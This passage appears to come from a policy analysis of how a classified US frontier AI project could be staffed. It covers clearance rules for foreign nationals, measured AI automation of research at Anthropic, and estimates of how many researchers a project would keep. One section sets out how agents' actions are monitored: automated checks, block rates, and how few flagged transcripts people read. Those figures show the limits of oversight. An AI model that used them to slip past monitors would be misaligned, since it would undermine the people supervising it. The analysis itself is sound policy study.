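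Congress had already barred citizens of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from the non-public areas of the three weapons laboratories. Since April 2025, they have needed a waiver from the energy secretary or the head of the weapons agency, who must tell Congress that the visit is in the national interest. Zhang reports that the law exempts green-card holders. Before it took effect, Los Alamos had about 100 people from the four countries, and Livermore had about 60 Chinese citizens without green cards.

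The Energy Department's new access rules, issued in March 2026, did not extend the ban to the other 14 laboratories. Chinese citizens can still work there, subject to extra review in sensitive fields. The rules also bar nationals of China and other listed countries from directly supervising a cleared contractor employee without a waiver. Chinese researchers lead some teams at frontier labs, so a similar rule could force a lab to reorganize even if those researchers had no access to classified information.

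A bill called the GATE Act would extend the ban to all 17 laboratories and add Cuba to the list. It would end existing approvals and bar new ones, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026). Senator Mike Lee's office said in June that Democrats were blocking the Senate version in committee (*Lee, Cotton Sound Alarm on Chinese Thieves in American Labs*, 2026). The Biden White House had opposed a similar proposal, arguing that it would limit work with Chinese and Russian experts on stopping the spread of weapons, according to the science policy news service FYI.

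The GATE Act's ban would affect the unclassified work around a Top Secret project. Chinese citizens are already excluded from the project itself. An AI company that moved its research to Argonne could keep its Chinese staff on unclassified work today, but under the act it would need a waiver for each of them.

### Matching the home to the obstacle

**Non-citizens.** No host institution could avoid the rule that keeps non-citizens out of Top Secret work. A cleared unit inside a frontier lab would do the least damage, because foreign colleagues could keep their jobs elsewhere in the company and still contribute unclassified ideas. The cleared researchers could use those colleagues' discoveries but couldn't share what they learned in the classified work. Over time the two groups would probably become more separate, and the company would have to choose where to put its best people.

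Researchers waiting for a clearance can work most productively at a national laboratory, which has open areas next to its secret ones. They could also work in a frontier lab's ordinary offices while they wait. If the project needed only vetting and not classification, the labs might not need to move. The RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) lists wider access to government personnel vetting as a form of voluntary cooperation. It rates voluntary cooperation low for security because such cooperation would improve protection only in some areas and only at companies that chose to take part.

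Researchers at an Energy Department laboratory would usually not have to take a routine polygraph. IDA's centers are among the worst choices for avoiding one, because they work for the NSA.

The cleared unit is best on pay, because researchers keep their salaries and shares. An established defense contractor could also match lab pay if the government allowed it, but its existing staff might resent new colleagues who earned several times as much.

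A civilian sponsor would do more than a change of employer to attract researchers who distrust the military. Some might join a center under the Energy Department's science office to study dangerous models but refuse to work for the Pentagon. Recruiting them to the weapons laboratories would be harder than to such a center, because the laboratories design nuclear bombs.

Government agencies and nonprofit FFRDCs have no shareholders, so they mostly avoid the problem of foreign investors. A lab could reduce it by housing the work in a subsidiary with its own board.

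A single national project would be the hardest to place, because it would need pay that matches the AI companies', a secure site and staff from several rival companies. The closest existing model is Los Alamos, where the government owns the site and a joint company runs it. The AI companies could form a similar company, employ the researchers through it and keep paying them in their own shares, although the conflict-of-interest terms would need some negotiating. The last change of operator at Los Alamos took about a year, from the final call for bids in October 2017 to the handover in November 2018. Most of the staff there kept their jobs and clearances, whereas an AI project would have to move and clear nearly everyone.

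## Does automated AI research reduce the number of people needed?

A single national project would be hard to staff partly because the government would have to clear nearly everyone in it. But if AI models write the code, run the experiments and choose most of the next steps, a few hundred cleared citizens might do the work that now takes a whole frontier lab. The project could then exclude non-citizens, turn away applicants with worrying foreign ties, and still have enough people.

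With automated AI research, a small team in late 2026 could probably match what a much larger one did two years earlier. But it would still fall behind a larger team with the same models, and losing any one of its best people would hurt it more.

### What Anthropic has measured

Nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic. In its September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (R&D) in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

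IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, reports that Claude leads 26 percent of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from a sample of its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff and models carried out each kind of task. A separate copy of Claude then rated the tasks on a scale proposed by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works entirely alone). "Leads" means AL4, where the model does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a person only supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at the "collaborates" level or higher, and none reached AL5.

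Claude graded Claude's work, and an independent rater might draw the line between collaborating and leading elsewhere, which would change the 26 percent figure. The rise since February is probably more reliable than the figure itself, since a lenient rater would have inflated both months. But the index can also jump when many tasks just below the line cross it at about the same time.

Anthropic said in its October filing to sell shares that Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code in September, as LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reported. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

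OpenAI and Google DeepMind don't appear to have published comparable measures. Sam Altman said in 2025 that he expected OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028.

### Why a share of code isn't a share of research

AI could plausibly write 90 percent of a company's code while doing 26 percent of its R&D, because writing code is only part of the job. Researchers also decide which experiments to run and interpret the results. If a researcher used to spend 30 percent of her week writing code and a model now writes 90 percent of that code, the model has taken over 27 percent of her week.

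Automation also changes how much code a company writes. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that nobody would otherwise have done, so the fixes didn't free anyone for other tasks. A writer for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed in October 2025 that engineers whose models wrote 90 percent of their code would be less than twice as productive, because models make low-value code so easy to produce. The models of late 2026 are much better, so the guess may now be too low, but the reasoning still applies. A reader of the group's blog objected more broadly that any "fraction of work done by AIs" ignores how AI changes which work a company does (Redwood Research).

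The gap shows up in Anthropic's own figures. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. But in a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported only about four times the output they would have had without AI. Anthropic thinks both numbers are too high. In a May review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, found that the company's staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and because people have difficulty judging how much AI speeds them up.

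### The bottleneck formula

Automating part of a job speeds up the whole job only until the remaining part becomes the limit. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Here *a* is the share of the original working time that models take over, and *s* is how many times faster they do that work. If models can do 26 of every 100 hours of research, people still have 74 hours of work left even if the models finish instantly, so the speed-up is at most 100/74, or about 1.35. If models can do 90 of the 100 hours, the speed-up is at most 10.

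By the same calculation, a team that works 1.35 times as fast could produce its old output with roughly 74 percent of its people, if those who stayed could do everyone's remaining work.

| Share of working time automated | Speed-up if models are 10 times faster | Speed-up if models are instant | People needed to match 1,000, if 10 times faster | People needed to match 1,000, if instant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
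| 26% | 1.3 | 1.35 | 766 | 740 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 | 550 | 500 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 | 190 | 100 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 | 109 | 10 |

The 10-times columns are more realistic because a person still supervises at AL4. If supervising a task takes a tenth as long as doing it, the company gains at most a factor of 10 on that task, however fast the model runs. This limit hardly matters at 26 percent, but at 90 percent it nearly doubles the staff needed, from 100 to 190.

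Anthropic's 26 percent does not fit the formula directly, for two reasons. The index is built from tasks, but the formula needs hours, so the result is inaccurate if the tasks Claude leads are shorter than the rest. The index also leaves out the help Claude gives on work that people still lead. That help is probably large, since more than 90 percent of the work involves at least collaboration with Claude, so 1.35 is likely too low.

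### How much faster Anthropic has become

The best outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the main result is that the models' scores have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

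The estimate is very uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The tests also consist largely of tasks with clear answers. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent. METR was still able to publish its overall conclusions, which were less cautious than Anthropic's. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private estimate was just below two (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*).

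Most of the gain comes from models helping researchers. Globaia, a website that summarises METR's findings, reports that models can't yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of training.

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling the work of each researcher. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. (Ajeya Cotra is at METR but did not work on the assessment.) A model's abilities depend on its algorithms and on the computing power that trains it. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double the total. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or roughly four to nine times. Researchers also need more labour to keep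 the same pace as they use up the easy ideas, so Cotra estimates that the required speedup today is about 10 times. Anthropic staff informally report about 12.

If that is right, each researcher now does the work of ten, and a cleared team a tenth the size of a lab could match the lab's output from before AI. Cotra would say the team could do better, since ten people working in parallel get less done than one person working ten times as fast. The estimate is also more compatible with the 26 percent than it seems. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly, people would have to do the other 74 percent about seven times as fast as before for a tenfold speedup overall. Claude would have to help them a lot as a collaborator, and nobody has measured that speedup directly.

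Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks METR gave AI too much credit for that acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but labs also use computing power to test ideas. If models let researchers try ten times as many ideas, a sensible lab buys more chips to test them. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experimental computing power to the power 0.45. If both grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55 percent of the acceleration, which reduces the share attributed to AI from METR's 80 percent to 44 percent.

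### A small team against a large one

Tadepalli's formula also shows a gap in the case for a small project. If models make every researcher ten times as productive, rival labs get the same gain, so the project's position relative to them still depends on staff and chips.

Suppose a classified project has the same models and computing power as a frontier lab but a tenth of its researchers. Under this formula, it would progress at 28 percent of the lab's pace. With half the researchers, it would progress at 68 percent of that pace. To match the lab's pace, it would need about 17 times the lab's experimental computing power with a tenth of the researchers, or 2.3 times with half.

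These numbers depend on exponents that are one researcher's estimate, and the formula treats all researchers as alike. The loss from a cut would be smaller than calculated if people in large teams get in each other's way, as Cotra believes, and larger if the most productive people are the ones who leave.

A national monopoly on large training runs would eliminate the project's American rivals but not its Chinese ones. If Chinese labs moved at the pace of today's American labs while the project moved at 28 percent of that pace, the Chinese labs would close the current gap of about three months in about four months. Merging several labs' computers would slow their catching up, because with four labs' chips and a tenth of one lab's staff, the project would reach about half of one lab's pace.

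Whether a few hundred people would be enough depends on what the project is for. A team that size might be plenty for a fixed job, such as code-breaking with an existing model or finding out whether a model is dangerous. But if the project has to stay ahead of everyone else, more good researchers still help.

### Does judgement become scarcer or cheaper?

Anthropic believes that people's remaining advantage is "research taste", meaning the ability to choose which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Anthropic's study of about 400,000 coding sessions, found that in a typical session people make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of those about how to do it. It also found that Claude does more work per instruction when the person knows more about the subject.

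Models, which need no clearance, could do most of the engineering in a classified project. But the few people directing them would matter far more, and vetting selects for citizenship and a simple family history, which have nothing to do with research taste. Losing a brilliant researcher to a slow investigation would do more damage to a team of 50, which might have only five like her, than to a lab of 1,000. Automation wouldn't raise the share of citizens among the people with the best judgement. Those people would also have more bargaining power, so their objections to military use or polygraphs would be harder to ignore.

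Other evidence suggests that models may learn judgement too. Anthropic picked 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone down a wrong path, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, compared their answers with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51 percent of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. But Anthropic had chosen these moments because the researcher had decided poorly. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong decision, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. That second result is the better guide to whether a project could do without its best people.

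In April 2026 Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on an open safety problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 percent of the gap between a poor result and the best possible one. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

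If models do acquire research taste, it will matter much less who is on the team. A competent citizen who passes vetting could direct the research nearly as well as a top researcher who failed it. A classified US project would then be easy to staff, but so would every rival project, including those in China.

### Who checks the models?

Anthropic has already hit a bottleneck of the kind Amdahl's law predicts. Once Claude was writing most of the code, human review of it became the limit, so Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change too. It later calculated that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, so someone else would have had to catch the other two thirds.

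Monitoring the agents raises the same problem on a larger scale. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems made over a billion checks on agents' actions in August and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews agents' past actions and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, of which people read about 50.

A government project might want more human checking than that, especially if it were building systems that its own staff considered dangerous. At Anthropic's scale, reading one flagged transcript in a hundred, at half an hour each, would take about 13 full-time reviewers. Reading one in ten would take 125. The reviewers would all need clearances, because the transcripts would be full of secrets, and enough knowledge of AI research to spot a subtle problem. Many of the people no longer needed for coding could end up reviewing transcripts instead.

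### Isolated networks

All of these measurements come from a company whose models can reach the internet, install new software and use huge computing clusters. A Top Secret project would have to run on isolated networks, and nobody has published a measurement of how well automated AI research works on them.

The formula suggests that isolation would do the most damage in the highly automated future that the small-team argument relies on. If models could do 90 percent of the work on an open network, and a third of that work depended on outside packages, documentation or services, isolation would cut the automated share to 60 percent and the maximum speed-up from 10 to 2.5. The same loss at today's 26 percent would cut the maximum speed-up only from 1.35 to 1.2.

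The project would also need up-to-date models. If it used models that companies had trained outside the project, each new version would have to pass a security review. At METR's estimated pace, a project using six-month-old models would be missing about as much progress as Anthropic used to make in a year. Training its own models would solve this, but then it would need the people who know how to train them.

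Compartments would also make it harder to automate research. To help every group, a model would need information about all of their work. But if the project trained a model on all its secrets, anyone who could query it might be able to extract them, which would largely defeat the purpose of the compartments. If each group had its own model instead, each model would have less information to draw on than an assistant at an ordinary lab does.

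### Could the government simply wait?

The writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's figures that Claude would lead most of the company's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that develops its own successors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as making a similar expectation the core of Anthropic's business plan.

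Vetting researchers in 2027 may still be worthwhile even if models are about to replace them. With an average wait, a contractor's employee who applied for a Top Secret clearance in January 2027 would get it around September, before Todd's trend reaches near-full automation. Clearing a few hundred people now would also cost little.

Extrapolating from one index over six months could also overstate or understate future automation. Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's estimate is well above that. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. But going from 26 percent to most of the work means automating the tasks that have so far been hardest to automate, and Anthropic acknowledges that the trend could flatten, though it thinks this unlikely. If it did, a government that had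 cleared no researchers would have neither the staff it needed nor AI that could replace them.

Waiting until models can run the project would also fail to protect training methods in the meantime, and the case for classification rests mainly on protecting them. Researchers and their models will be working out those methods during 2027. By the time models could run the project, thousands of uncleared people would know how they had been built.

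Even if research were fully automated, the project would employ people. Anthropic expects that computing power would then determine the pace of research and that most human effort would move to checking and oversight. The staff would include reviewers, security officers and data center technicians. The project would also need some senior researchers to judge whether the models were building what the government had asked for, and the best candidates would be the people who had spent the previous year training those models outside the program.

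## How many of today's researchers could a classified project keep?

Of every 1,000 technical staff who now build frontier models in the United States, a classified project would probably keep about 300 if it left them on company payrolls. The plausible range is about 160 to 475, and most of the uncertainty is about how many would agree to join. Automation may let a project manage with fewer people, but it doesn't raise the share of current researchers the project could keep.

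### How many people build a frontier model

Chinese labs give the clearest view of team size because some of their papers list core contributors separately from everyone else who helped. *GLM-5* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists 48 core contributors to a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lists 38 for an Alibaba model that handles speech and video as well as text. At DeepSeek, 31 of the 356 credited researchers worked on all seven of the lab's main papers, according to the Hoover Institution.

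*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (Agarwal, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) credits more than 90 people for two models that OpenAI released for free in 2025. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Aagnes, Abdelhamed and colleagues, 2026), which covers Google's free models, lists more than twice as many surnames from A to H. These lists include executives such as Sam Altman, who did not write training code, and may omit people who invented methods the models inherited. The companies' flagship models probably take more people to build.

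Total headcount is an upper limit on the size of the team. In February 2023, a month before it released GPT-4, OpenAI had 375 employees of all kinds, according to The Information. By July 2026 it had about 4,500 (Palazzolo, in *OpenAI*). Anthropic had about 3,000 in May (Palazzolo, in *Anthropic*), though Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* gives 4,747 for June.

Most of these people don't do research. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) found that research made up 12 percent of Anthropic's open jobs and 7 percent of OpenAI's in March 2026. If current staff had the same mix, each company would have between 300 and 600 researchers. The true number is probably higher, because the surge in sales hiring is recent. The engineers who keep training runs going would need access too. Unify, a sales software company,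 estimated that OpenAI had about 1,480 people in engineering out of a total staff of a little over 2,600.

A starting team of 1,000 is therefore a reasonable round estimate of how many people at one large lab would need to see the secrets. The core group the work depends on is much smaller, probably between 30 and 50 people.

### The estimate

The number a project keeps is its starting team multiplied by three shares:

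kept = N × c × e × w

Here *N* is the size of the starting team, *c* is the share who are US citizens, *e* is the share of those citizens who would pass vetting, and *w* is the share of those passing who would agree to join. With pessimistic guesses of 0.4, 0.85 and 0.3 for *c*, *e* and *w*, a project would keep about 100 of 1,000 researchers. With optimistic guesses of 0.7, 0.95 and 0.8, it would keep about 530.

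Published figures can narrow two of the three shares. The earlier estimate of the citizen share was 50 to 65 percent. CSET's 2020 survey suggests that 38 percent would be willing to join if only the people who felt positive about Pentagon-funded work would, and about 77 percent if the neutral ones would too. Both willingness figures are still assumptions, because CSET didn't ask about joining a secret program. Nobody has published a clearance denial rate that fits AI researchers, so the estimate that 85 to 95 percent would be cleared remains a guess.

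With these ranges, the project would keep between 160 and 475 people, or about 300 at the midpoints. The table changes one share at a time and holds the other two at their midpoints.

| Share | Low | High | Kept at low | Kept at high | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens | 0.50 | 0.65 | 259 | 336 | 77 |
| Pass vetting | 0.85 | 0.95 | 281 | 314 | 33 |
| Willing | 0.38 | 0.77 | 197 | 398 | 201 |

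With the other estimates at their midpoints, raising either the share of researchers who are citizens or the share willing to join by ten percentage points would add about 52 people. Uncertainty about willingness affects the result more because its plausible range is much wider. Willingness is also the share a government can change fastest, through who employs the researchers and what it promises about how their work would be used. Easier clearance adjudication would help much less, because most citizens would probably pass anyway.

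### Why the shares affect each other

Multiplying the shares assumes that they are unrelated, which is wrong and could make the estimate too high or too low. For example, a citizen who recently took psychedelics is more likely to fail vetting and also less likely to apply. If everyone who would fail vetting would also refuse to join, vetting would remove no one else, and the project would keep about 330 people instead of 300.

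Excluding non-citizens, about 425 of the 1,000 researchers, would discourage some citizens from joining. If a fifth of the citizens who were otherwise willing refused because their closest collaborators couldn't join, the total would fall from 300 to 240. Each refusal would then give someone else a reason to refuse, an effect that a fixed share can't represent.

Senior researchers are more likely than average to be citizens, but they have also had more time to sell shares and receive job offers, so they may find it easier to leave.

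### Losing a few leaders

A project that kept 300 researchers on average could still lose the people who matter most. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) gives the example of a lab that can run only ten large experiments at a time. An exceptional researcher gets useful insights from three of them and a very good one from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they find the same two insights. Top researchers also remember the results of expensive experiments that rivals haven't run.

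Epoch AI estimates that superstar researchers earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues. The gap in ability is probably smaller, because a slight edge is worth a lot of money when hundreds of millions of people use the resulting model. A lab with many exceptional researchers also loses less when one of them leaves. But small groups are vulnerable to bad luck even if their members are only slightly better than everyone else. Suppose five people know how to make a lab's largest training runs work, and each has the average 30 percent chance of ending up in the project. There is a 17 percent chance that none of them does and a 16 percent chance that at least three do. So two labs could each keep 300 people, and only one of them might still be able to train a frontier model.

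DeepSeek has kept releasing models despite losing people. *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) marks the authors who had left by the time of publication, and they make up eight of the 90 whose first names begin with A to L. But DeepSeek's 31-person core stayed the same size, and losing 9 percent is very different from losing 70 percent at once.

Keeping a lab's computing power would partly offset the loss of researchers. Lab researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected computing power for experiments to be a bottleneck even if there were plenty of labour. By Greenblatt's formula, a team with 30 percent of a lab's staff and all its chips would progress at about half the lab's pace, assuming those staff were typical of the whole.

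### Three kinds of project, with and without allies

Researchers' willingness to join depends on the form of the project. The table below assumes that 75 percent of eligible citizens would join a cleared team inside their own company, and that 30 percent would join a national project that merged three labs and moved people to a remote site.

The last column adds nationals of allied countries, assuming they would pass vetting and agree to join at the same rates as citizens. Judging by where top researchers took their first degrees, perhaps a fifth of the non-citizens come from Europe, Canada, Japan and other allies.

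| Arrangement | Starting pool | Willing | Kept | Kept with allied nationals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cleared team inside a company | 1,000 | 0.75 | 390 | 445 |
| Cleared contractor program | 1,000 | 0.575 | 300 | 340 |
| Single national project | 3,000 | 0.30 | 465 | 535 |

A cleared team of 50 could choose from 390 people, which is enough unless the subject is narrow. If a lab had 40 people who understood code-breaking well, the same shares would leave it with about 16. The NSA's cryptography proposals could face this shortage even though they are the most modest form of classification under discussion.

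The national project would keep about 465 people, roughly 155 from each lab. That looks adequate compared with Aschenbrenner's "few hundred", though his figure leaves out data center staff. If a ban on large training runs elsewhere raised the share of people willing to join to 50 percent, the project would keep about 775.

Exceptions for citizens of allied countries raise the number of researchers kept by roughly 15 percent in every row. For the contractor program, that is about 45 people, roughly as many as the government would gain by raising willingness eight or nine percentage points. Current rules limit these staff to Secret information, so a Top Secret project would need new rules. The exceptions would not cover Chinese or Indian citizens, who are probably the two largest groups of non-citizens at the labs. The exceptions would matter most where an ally's citizen is hard to replace,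 for example if one of only five people who can run a large training job is British.

### Who could start when

Suppose the contractor program began at a company that already had a facility clearance. Going by the shares used earlier, about 160 of its 300 people would be citizens from birth and 140 would be naturalised. The timings here are assumptions based on the average clearance waits.

In the first month, perhaps 80 people could start on interim clearances, nearly all of them born in the United States and with no problems on their security forms. Some agencies would let people with interim clearances do very little. By the eighth month, most of the other citizens from birth and perhaps a third of the naturalised researchers would have finished the clearance process, bringing the total to around 205. The remaining 95 would mostly be people with close relatives abroad, and some of them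 would take until month eighteen. A polygraph that began only after the investigation would push all of these dates back.

Labs were already losing 11 to 20 percent of their staff a year before anyone had to wait for a clearance. At those rates, 15 to 27 of the 95 would leave before month eighteen, and people shut out of their own team's work would probably leave faster. The project would start with the most heavily American part of its staff and get its full range of expertise a year and a half later, if at all.

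### Where replacements would come from

A contractor program that kept 300 of 1,000 people would have to fill or do without 700 jobs. Many of those are engineering jobs, which the labs fill with people who have never worked at a frontier lab. BestHub's *What Types of Engineers Anthropic Hires*, a careers site's analysis of 1,680 résumés, counts 405 engineers who came from Google and 273 from Meta, but only about 94 who came directly from other frontier labs. Only 13.7 percent have doctorates. The site is a weak source, but its findings are consistent with how fast Anthropic has grown.

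Anthropic's early history is also the best evidence of how quickly newcomers become useful. It grew from 85 people to about 300 during 2023, so by December at least 70 percent of its staff had been there less than a year. In March 2024 it released Claude 3, whose largest version rivalled GPT-4. But some of the newcomers worked in sales or administration, and the rest learned from founders who had built models at OpenAI. Anthropic could also hire from anywhere.

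DeepSeek has absorbed people even faster. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 83 authors whose first names begin with A to H, and 39 of them are not on the author list for V4, released a few months earlier. Some may already have been at the company, working on something else.

Cleared software engineers at defense contractors are the quickest replacements, since the government has already vetted them. They would need frontier pay, and some would need to learn how to train models across thousands of chips. Staff at the weapons laboratories know more about computing at that scale, because they run some of the world's largest supercomputers on closed networks, but hardly any have trained a frontier model. Each person the project hired from the laboratories would also leave a gap in nuclear weapons work. Nobody has published how long either group takes to learn the job.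 Judging from Anthropic's experience, an engineer would probably need six months to a year, and anyone expected to choose the research direction would probably need considerably longer.

Hiring new graduates would be slower still. US universities award roughly 1,000 doctorates a year to citizens and green-card holders across all fields of computer science, and labs and universities compete for the good ones. A citizen who applied for a clearance on the day she was hired would wait about eight months, so she probably wouldn't be fully useful until her second year. An agency could shorten the delay by sponsoring students for clearances before they graduate.

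If the project grew by 60 percent a year, as DeepSeek's author list did, it would take about two and a half years to get from 300 people back to 1,000. That list includes people who have left, so expanding a staff that fast would be harder than it sounds.

The replacements wouldn't have to rediscover everything. Epoch AI points out that know-how spreads between labs through gossip, job moves and published results, and that a lab tries harder to reproduce a breakthrough once it knows someone has managed it. A project would also have the company's code and records. Unwritten know-how is harder to pass on, and the 300 researchers who stayed would have to teach it while doing their own research. Training the replacements would be much easier before the work became secret, while the 425 non-citizens could still legally explain it to them.
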